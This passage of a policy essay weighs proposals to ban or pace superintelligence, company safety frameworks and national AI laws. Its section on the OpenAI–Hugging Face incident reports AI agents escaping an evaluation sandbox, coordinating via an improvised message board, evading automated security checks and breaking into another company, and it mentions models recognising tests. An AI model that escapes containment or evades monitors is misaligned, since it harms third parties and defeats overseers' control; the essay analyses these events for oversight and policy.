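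Anthony Aguirre, now president and chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, would allow more. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that acts autonomously, works across many fields, and matches or exceeds top human ability. Aguirre would ban systems that combine all three properties, and especially superintelligence. Companies could still build "Tool AI", which might be brilliant at designing drugs but unable to run a company. Governments would cap the compute used to train and run AI. They would also make developers strictly liable for harm from the most dangerous systems, while protecting those who build safer ones. People might lift the ban later, once they had the scientific understanding and institutions to do so safely, but Aguirre wants humanity as a whole to make that decision.

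By September 2026, Aguirre wanted governments to act immediately. His *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) called on every country to require two licences, one before development and one before release. To get either, a company would have to guarantee that its system was safe and controllable. He also called for a halt to recursive self-improvement, criminal liability for executives whose systems do serious harm, and the exclusion of companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. Exclusion matters because most countries have no frontier developer to license, but many have customers that a developer would not want to lose.

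In his November 2026 essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He wants to slow AI development instead. In September, he explained the urgency by saying that a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

The September essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies and governments in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states, as far as they could verify compliance. The steps could happen in a different order.

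The November essay adds five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes:

1. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would test frontier models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
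3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. For example, developers might have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Under the second principle, officials would need to find that a model posed an unacceptable risk, and to follow a defined process. If they couldn't reach a decision, the work would presumably continue. The waiting period is closer to a precondition, but it ends on a fixed date whatever anyone has learned by then. (Anthropic's own version lasts 14 days.)

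Amodei now accepts part of Karpf's objection to letting the industry set its own pace. Stanton reports that Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company that ignores the rules can endanger everyone.

| Proposal | What someone must show | Who decides | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | Unspecified | The ban continues |
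| Scher and colleagues' treaty | A record of alignment successes, agreement on methods, controls on misuse, a monitored project | The United States and China, plus any later council members | The ban continues |
| Aguirre's gates | Enough scientific understanding and capacity to govern | Humanity as a whole | The gates stay closed |
| Aguirre's licences | That a system is safe and controllable, before development and again before release | Each country | The company may not proceed |
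| Amodei's principles | To block a model, that it poses an unacceptable risk | National government | Work continues within the speed limits |

### What would show scientific consensus

Two of these proposals depend on experts agreeing, and the *Statement on Superintelligence* requires them to agree on an unusually broad claim, that superintelligence "will be done safely". Whether a method of controlling AI works is a scientific question, but safety also depends on whether a company in a hurry will use that method properly, and computer scientists have no special authority on that.

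A survey is the simplest way to look for consensus, but the result depends largely on the risk level and the share of experts chosen as thresholds. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. The other 62% put the risk below 10%, which would be consensus if the definition required most experts to do so, but would fall far short if it required 90%.

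Anyone measuring expert consensus would also have to choose which experts to survey. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, while about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. In a survey of everyone at the conferences, people who had never used the most advanced unreleased models could outvote those who had. Surveying only company researchers would mean relying on people whose salaries and shares depend on the answer. Surveys are therefore better at revealing disagreement than at establishing safety. For example, a survey in which a third of the field expected disaster would show that there was no consensus, even if a government claimed there was one.

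A standing panel could examine confidential evidence, question developers and publish its reasons. One already exists, the UN-backed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. After the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, it warned in September 2026 that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre. Clearing a system is much harder than issuing a warning, because one serious incident can justify a warning, while clearance requires the panel to rule out failures that nobody has seen. The panel would also need access to the system, which the developer controls. Governments may want a say in the wording too, as they have with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries they approve line by line.

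A vote of regulators would at least produce a decision on a known date, with people who had to answer for it. But it would only show that the regulators agreed. Fifteen of twenty might vote to proceed because their countries expected to get rich. The first two members of the council Scher and colleagues propose are rivals, so neither is likely to approve a project that mainly helps the other. But they could agree for a bad reason, such as a recession that made both governments desperate for growth.

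A workable condition would probably use all three methods. A panel would assess the evidence and publish any dissent, a survey would show whether the panel disagreed with the wider field, and regulators would vote. They should vote on a narrower question than whether superintelligence is safe, which Mowshowitz doubts anyone can ever prove. He thinks the realistic aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The panel could instead consider whether the safety case for a particular system, with particular controls, shows that the risk is below a stated number.

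### Conditions that nobody can meet

One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both of the statement's conditions. Perhaps none has, but people could learn from house fires and car crashes because survivors vastly outnumbered the dead. New medicines must meet something like the first condition, and regulators approve dozens every year.

Ball's version of the objection is harder to answer. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had opposed superintelligence forever. The phrase "until proven safe" worried him because he couldn't see how research would continue in practice. Drug companies can try a new medicine on a few volunteers before they sell it to millions, but the first trial of a superintelligence might be a disaster. Scientists may need to study systems close to superintelligence to learn how to control it, and a strict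 ban would stop anyone from building them.

Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, researchers could keep working with existing models and train medium-sized ones under supervision. That would be enough for safety research if those models had most of the relevant weaknesses. But Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too primitive to teach safety researchers much. If today's models have the same limitation, the ban would prevent researchers from gathering the evidence needed to lift it.

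One solution is to relax the ban in stages, allowing slightly more capable systems after each successful period. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats ending an agreement as one form of relaxing it, and grades possible conditions for doing so against explicit criteria. Settling these conditions before a ban begins, when nobody yet knows whose system will qualify first, would help.

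A ban could also stay in place after the reasons for it no longer apply. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worries that a short moratorium could become permanent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. The people with the most influence over the decision will usually be neither very old nor very sick, so each time they will have a personal reason to wait a bit longer.

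An expiry date on the ban would prevent endless delay, but a deadlocked council would let the ban lapse even if the evidence had got worse. Scher and colleagues prefer a treaty of unlimited duration with a review conference every three years. The choice between the two depends on how much worse it would be to build too early than too late.

### When waiting is worth the cost

A simple calculation helps with that comparison. Let B be the benefit of a superintelligence that works as intended and L the loss from a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is p₀ if people build now and p₁ if they wait. Waiting also reduces the benefit by D. Then:

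Value of building now = (1 − p₀)B − p₀L

Value of waiting = (1 − p₁)(B − D) − p₁L

Subtracting the first from the second shows that waiting is better when:

(p₀ − p₁)(B + L) > (1 − p₁)D

The left side is the reduction in risk multiplied by the difference in value between success and catastrophe. The right side is the loss from delay multiplied by the chance that there is still a benefit to lose.

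Suppose a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as success would be good, so L = 9B, and waiting cuts the risk from 10% to 5%. The left side is 0.05 × 10B, or 0.5B, and the right side is 0.95D. Waiting is therefore better if the loss from delay is less than about 53% of B. If each year of delay loses 3% of B, waiting 17 years would still be better than not waiting.

The result depends on using the time well. If waiting cuts the risk only from 10% to 9%, it justifies giving up at most 11% of the benefit, or less than four years. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn so much from current models about what can go wrong.

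People could also choose never to build superintelligence, which has a value of zero in this calculation. Building now is better only if p₀ is less than B/(B + L). With L = 9B, that limit is 10%, so in this example building now is no better than never building.

Bostrom reaches a very different limit by counting only people who are already alive. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If p is the risk of annihilation, building immediately increases life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any p below about 97%. He compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

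In the terms used above, Bostrom's B is 1,360 extra years of life, and his L is the 40 years that people would have had anyway. His L is therefore about one thirty-fourth of B, whereas in the earlier example L was nine times B. This roughly 300-fold difference explains most of the gap between 97% and 10%. Someone who cares about future generations, or about humanity surviving at all, will put L much higher than Bostrom does here. He acknowledges that his paper leaves out future generations, and he does not present it as support for any particular policy.

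Even on his assumptions, it is sometimes best to wait. His formula for the ideal delay, in years, is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here m₀ is the annual death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r measures how quickly safety work reduces the risk. If the initial risk is 10% and it halves every year, r is about 0.69 and the ideal delay is about 1.6 years, which brings the risk down to 3.4%. This delay is close to the year or two Amodei hopes for. If the risk falls by only a tenth each year, the ideal delay under the formula is zero.

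Small changes in what people value can greatly change the best time to launch superintelligence. In one table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where the initial risk is 50% and safety work reduces it by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately. If people value each future year of life 3% less than the year before, the best choice is to wait 29 years.

Delaying superintelligence could cause many deaths by delaying cures. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But only some of these deaths can be blamed on waiting, because people can use less dangerous AI to look for cures in the meantime. This is a large part of Aguirre's case for Tool AI. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments would justify a longer wait if they arrived before superintelligence.

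His model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its constant death rate of 1 in 40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, but the actual figure is 62 million, or about 0.75% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence ended all death on its first day, a one-year delay would save more lives than were lost if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

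Bostrom's more elaborate models come closer to setting a precondition. In one, researchers repeatedly test the finished system, and the decision to launch depends on the results. The tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but they can usually identify a very dangerous system. He recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing before full deployment, because researchers learn most from studying the finished system.

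Scher and colleagues want to stop development before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Once one exists, inspectors would have to control everyone who could run it as well as everyone who could train another. A late pause also depends on keeping the finished system contained, and an OpenAI agent has already escaped from a training sandbox. Bostrom may be right that research done during a late pause is more valuable, but the researchers would need much better containment than OpenAI had.

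### When a rival does not wait

The calculation so far assumes that nobody else builds superintelligence during the delay, but critics of a moratorium think somebody will. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warning that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Amodei also opposes a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

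In the earlier example, waiting cuts the risk from 10% to 5%. If the delay also reduces the benefit by 10% and there is no rival, waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.9B − 0.05 × 9B, or 0.405B, while building now is worth zero.

Now let q be the probability that a rival finishes first. Suppose its system also has a 10% risk of catastrophe, but the country that waited gets only half the benefit if the system works, because an unfriendly government controls it. That outcome is worth 0.9 × 0.5B − 0.1 × 9B, or −0.45B. Waiting is still better than building now if:

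(1 − q) × 0.405B > q × 0.45B

This is true when q is below about 47%. If the rival is more reckless and its system has a 20% risk, the limit falls to about 22%. If the rival is just as careful and would share the benefits fully, waiting is never the worse choice.

A country's chance of losing the race by pausing depends on how far ahead it is. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. On that estimate, a three-month pause would be fairly safe, but a two-year pause would almost certainly give up the lead. Bostrom thinks a pause is least troublesome when the leading developer uses some of its own lead for extra precautions, but he notes that leads are now only a few months. Amodei wants to lengthen the American lead. Stanton reports that Amodei would combine domestic rules with export controls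 on chips, blocks on China's remote access to data centres, and better protection against theft.

The argument for racing also assumes that winning ends the race. If the rival still builds its own superintelligence, with the same 10% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises to 19%. The winner could avoid that by using its superintelligence to stop others from building their own, but this would give it the unaccountable power that other guardrails are supposed to prevent.

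If both countries wait, q is zero and waiting is worth 0.405B to each. Building now is worth nothing in this example, so neither gains by building while the other waits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses game theory to make a similar case, that under some conditions a state's own interests favour a moratorium. But suppose being the only country with superintelligence brings an extra prize, W. Building while the other side waits is then worth 0.9W, so each country is tempted to cheat if W is more than 45% of B. Many leaders probably think it is. A promise to wait would not be enough for them, and each side would need a way to check that the other was waiting.

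Ball thinks that preventing superintelligence everywhere could be worse than the race to build it, because prevention would take a global organisation with essentially unchecked power. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the tools for enforcing their treaty, but they think the current path is more dangerous because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. Mowshowitz doubts that these are the only two choices, and Bostrom describes a more modest option. If American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors confirmed that their biggest AI centres were idle.

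Even that would require more cooperation than governments have managed so far. Aguirre reports that Finland, Norway and 20 other countries declared at the United Nations in September 2026 that people must keep control of AI. The next day, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

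## What the AI companies promise and how they have kept their promises

National laws cover only part of what frontier developers do, and international rules barely exist, so the companies have set most of their own limits. They don't claim these limits are enough. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that OpenAI believes "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules. But the companies' promises are several years old, so they have a longer record than most other guardrails for frontier AI.

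### Who decides inside a company

A safety framework first defines levels of danger. For example, a developer might put a model in the top level if it could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus. A specialist team tests each new model against these levels, and executives use the results to decide whether to release the model, add safeguards or stop. A board committee can overrule the executives. Employees who think something has gone wrong can report it to someone above their managers.

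*Coordinated Pausing* extends this idea to the whole industry. When a model fails its tests, its developer would pause some of its work, and other developers would hear about the failure and pause related work. They would resume only after meeting safety thresholds. In the voluntary version of the scheme, only public pressure holds companies to it.

The first weakness is that the company sets the danger levels and can change them. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

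The campaign group ControlAI points out that tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't show that it lacks one, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) also disputes the assumption that a company can safely test a model before deciding whether to release it. Testing an AI agent means running it with access to a computer, so a capable enough agent can do damage during the test.

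The executives who read the results usually own shares in the company and have a launch date to meet. Directors are further removed from these pressures, but they mostly know what the executives tell them, and their formal powers may be of little use in a crisis. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's board fired Altman on a Friday in November 2023 and rehired him within the week. The directors had complained about Altman's candour, not about a dangerous model, so this didn't directly test their power to stop one. Still, they had full legal authority to dismiss him and couldn't keep him out once employees and investors took his side.

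### Commitments that changed

Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised in it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

A respectable argument for the change is that if the most careful developer stops and the others don't, the others set the pace, and the world may be no safer. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and a promise to stop is only useful if it holds when stopping is expensive. Amodei's remaining condition for stopping is a belief that nobody could build AI safely. That is much harder to meet than the old condition, which depended on the state of a particular model and its safeguards, because executives would have to reach a conclusion about the whole field that would put them out of business.

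Anthropic did at least change its promise openly, and it has been criticised for it. Shortly before its shares began trading in November 2026, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. The organisers complained that it warned about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and they cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The statement is harder to dismiss as the view of one faction because both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster signed it, though the two groups probably have different reasons for disliking Anthropic. Their signatures are much better evidence of Anthropic's reputation among well-informed people than of how it handles its models.

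OpenAI has a longer history of abandoned commitments. In July 2023, it set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI smarter than people and promised the team 20% of its compute over four years. Bilge notes that the company disbanded the team within a year and never fulfilled the pledge.

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also broken up its Preparedness team, which judged whether models had reached the framework's danger levels. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the newspaper's sources said the company had divided the work among existing teams at the end of July, but OpenAI denied disbanding the team. Both accounts may be partly true, since a team can keep its name after its senior researchers have moved elsewhere. Splitting it up might improve testing if the researchers now work closer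 to the people who build the models. But a separate team can compare results across the company and has less stake in any one launch. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) adds that OpenAI's heads of ethics and safety systems had both recently left.

OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that its forthcoming Astra model would have "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its framework. According to Bilge, the framework tells OpenAI to halt development of a model that reaches that level. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold and delayed Astra. In November, it released an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends partly on whether the rule applies only when it finds that a model has critical capabilities, or also when it can't show that the model lacks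 them. A framework that puts the burden of proof on the developer would treat both cases the same way.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had got into its systems. OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own AI agents had broken in after escaping from a cybersecurity evaluation. It told Hugging Face and announced its involvement the next day.

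OpenAI's employees had seen signs of trouble much earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission and that one was using an improvised message board. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff traced the alarm to agents using the board but decided that the evaluation could continue.

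OpenAI's security team opened a formal incident on 5 July, after the agents had knocked out an internal service. The team repaired the service, and the evaluations resumed. The leaders of the response didn't know about the message board, although two groups of their colleagues had already come across it. The agents got into Hugging Face within a week.

OpenAI also had a tool that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The company already used it on much of its other work, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI later calculated that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The models customers used had several layers of protection that the internal tests lacked. This makes sense if the main danger comes from customers, but it is a serious mistake when a model can do harm before its release.

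OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It now requires monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, use tools in training or evaluations. Most importantly, responders to a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This reverses the default in June, when staff needed a reason to stop the evaluation. Unannounced drills at night would show whether tired engineers will follow the rule and halt an expensive training run.

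OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist, Greenblatt, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They wrote in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports their finding that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but put less effort into avoiding humans. A reasonably attentive person might have caught the agents, and one team nearly did in May.

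The investigators mainly studied the agents' behavior and looked little at the managers'. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods leave out late May, when someone first noticed the problem but the right people did not hear about it.

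The public depends largely on OpenAI for that part of the story, and the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversaw the company's own review. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found the outside investigation far more revealing than OpenAI's report, which he criticised for including little about decision-making and safety culture. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation would need much more access, including the power to interview staff and rerun the models.

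OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing a detailed account that embarrassed it. It had less choice about disclosing the incident itself, because Hugging Face had already reported the break-in. Several US states were also demanding that OpenAI preserve its documents.

### When employees raise the alarm

Two OpenAI employees warned executives about this kind of failure months before it happened. In emails that The New York Times saw, they worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no new security measures, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which reprinted part of the Times investigation.

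Five people told Reuters that staff had been raising security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports.

*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times investigation, includes an OpenAI spokesman's reply that the company takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for raising concerns. Employees said that OpenAI's chief information security officer and its president, Brockman, made most of the everyday security decisions.

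The employees complained specifically about monitoring during testing, and OpenAI's own investigation later found that its best monitoring tool hadn't covered the tests in question. That makes their account much more credible, even though anonymous accusations are easy to make after a disaster and a large company probably receives many warnings that come to nothing.

The two employees reached the right executives, so a better reporting channel would not by itself have helped. Those executives were also responsible for releasing the models on time. A warning would have had a better chance with someone who had no stake in the launch, could stop the tests and had to answer in writing by a fixed date. Employees also need somewhere to go if the answer is bad. Going to a regulator or a journalist can end a career, and employees with a lot of company shares would lose money if the warning delayed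 a product. Without legal protection, a company will hear mainly from people who can afford to lose their jobs.

Some employees have tried speaking out together. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at frontier developers, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Critics replied that the companies were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). That criticism is fair to make of a chief executive, but not of a junior engineer who signed without any power to slow the work.

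### The White House Accord

The main political response to that summer's failures was another set of promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop models from breaking into other systems.
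2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This is a sensible design, borrowed in outline from how banks manage risk. OpenAI discovered in July that its monitoring, though good, didn't cover the cybersecurity tests. The second layer addresses that weakness, since a team whose only job was to check where the monitoring was running might have noticed the gap. The fourth layer would give that team a way around executives worried about a launch date.

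But the Accord is voluntary, creates no new regulatory requirements and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The companies choose their own auditors, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out the standards. The text says governments might eventually turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the agreement only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

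Signing the Accord required almost nothing of the companies, because they could later define for themselves what they had promised. Even a company that cared only about profit would have been happy to stand beside the president and sign. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed too, although he had publicly disagreed with the campaign for a slower pace earlier that month. The Accord would become useful evidence if companies published what their auditors found, or if a board committee stopped a launch and said so publicly.

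### Grading the promises

The Future of Life Institute compares companies more systematically in its *AI Safety Index*. Its researchers gather public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire, and sort the evidence into six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. A panel of independent experts then grades each company from A to F in each area. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest overall grade, a C+. None of the eight companies got better than a D for "existential safety", which covers their plans for keeping control of AI at least as capable as people.

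Within three months of those grades, Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause, and within eight, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The experts had not graded generously, and a C+ doesn't mean that nothing will go wrong. But their method depends heavily on what companies publish or choose to disclose. An outsider reading OpenAI's documents could have learned that the company monitored its models' reasoning, but probably not that the monitoring left out some of its riskiest tests. The institute also campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so readers may want to give more weight to its ranking of the companies than to how low all the grades are.

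### How much Anthropic's delay achieved

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic might extend the delay if it isn't satisfied in January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened.

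The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimated how long the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median estimate in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better training methods during the delay and use them when pretraining starts.

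Anthropic also promised not to use any model that advances the frontier to do capabilities research for 14 days after training it. Lifland expects this to make more difference if the company keeps it up. In his model, the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers lose little by waiting because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

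In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the philosopher and mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls Anthropic's 14-day offer inadequate. He compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the edge of a canyon who proposes to slow down very slightly when he ought to stop. Lifland also wants a pause, but he thinks the experiment is useful practice for a longer wait.

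If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, it could prevent a disaster without slowing AI at all. But Amodei himself has argued that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and these measures together provide a small fraction of that time.

### The race to the top

Amodei's broader defence of building dangerous technology while warning about it is that a careful company at the frontier can start a "race to the top", in which competition pushes its rivals to become more careful too. In his November essay, he explains how this works in recruitment. When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

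There is some evidence that practices spread this way. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks within a year of Anthropic's first one. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, according to Parekh. Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators a few weeks before the Accord called for companies to have outside evaluators. By then, companies also faced other pressures, including the Hugging Face incident.

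Amodei acknowledges the main difficulty, which is that a company has more influence when it is ahead, but getting ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the influence does not justify the acceleration. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic pulls its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and that even its best practices are far from adequate. He also suspects that some job candidates praise Anthropic's practices to fit in there, which could mislead its rivals about what recruits care about.

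Karpf objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, since he wants the government to require practices that the company has already adopted. This doesn't make the proposals bad. A restaurant with a clean kitchen has selfish reasons to support hygiene inspections, and diners still benefit from them. But Karpf's objection suggests that companies will be slow to propose the rules that would hurt them most.

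The disagreement depends on how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals and how much it has improved their behaviour, compared with a world in which it never existed, which nobody can observe. The argument that rivals will copy Anthropic is strongest for practices that help a company recruit and require little sacrifice, such as publishing a framework or sharing research. It is much weaker for a long pause, because a company that pauses alone gives up the lead that made others want to copy it. Anthropic's February decision fits this pattern.

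### Which acts were costly enough to count

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead to do the right thing. Mowshowitz considers the record mixed, since the company has sometimes made sacrifices, sometimes not, and sometimes had little choice. Each act should be judged by how likely an uncommitted company would have been to do the same.

Anthropic's early decision to delay Claude may be some of the best evidence that it acts on its safety commitments. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company held back the first version for roughly six months because it was unsure the model was safe. A start-up with almost no customers and no commitment to safety would have had strong reasons to release it. However, this account comes from Amodei, who may be remembering a decision with several motives. Anthropic was also a small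 private company at the time, and it now has public shareholders and far more to lose.

Anthropic's recent delay in training a model is weaker evidence of its commitment. The company lost some computing time and possibly some of its lead. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down. But Anthropic's share price rose. Executives couldn't have been sure of that in advance, yet they must have known that the announcement would answer some of the criticism surrounding the company's stock market debut. If an uncommitted company would have been half as likely as a committed one to announce the delay, an observer who thought there was a 50% chance that Anthropic was committed should raise that to 67%. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people from building models to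 safety work may be more convincing, because the company gives up more of their model-building work the longer the transfer lasts. An outside evaluator could check whether they are still doing safety work in a year.

OpenAI's pauses were probably more expensive. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported the first in August, and Lotz describes another delay in September, after an internal model got around security controls to reach the internet. But the pauses followed serious failures, when even a company with no interest in safety might have stopped to fix its systems and calm the authorities. Altman also said that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so it wasn't giving up much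 money. Karpf thinks Anthropic's refusal to delay its own share sale showed that Amodei put his commercial ambitions first.

Anthropic's decision in January about whether to start the training run will provide better evidence about the company. If its security and alignment work is unfinished and a rival has just released a stronger model, a further delay would be expensive, and investors might not welcome it a second time. Anthropic could make the decision more informative by publishing in advance its conditions for starting the run and letting an outside evaluator decide whether it has met them.

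## National laws: duties, licences and orders to stop

No US law is designed to stop a developer such as Anthropic from starting a training run before its safety work is finished. California can fine a developer for hiding a danger or ignoring its own published policy, but not for building something dangerous and describing it honestly. The European Union can go further, but mostly after a model reaches the European market.

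Laws on frontier AI differ in whom they cover, what companies must disclose and how quickly companies must report incidents. The laws differ more in whether a developer needs permission, who can order it to stop, what proof that order requires, and how large the penalties are for disobeying.

### The laws already passed

The EU's AI Act gives officials the most power. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The developer doesn't need permission to release the model. But since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The maximum fine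 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. A company could argue that this exemption covers an internal evaluation like the one OpenAI's agents escaped from. The Commission could reply that, under the Act, developers are expected to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life.

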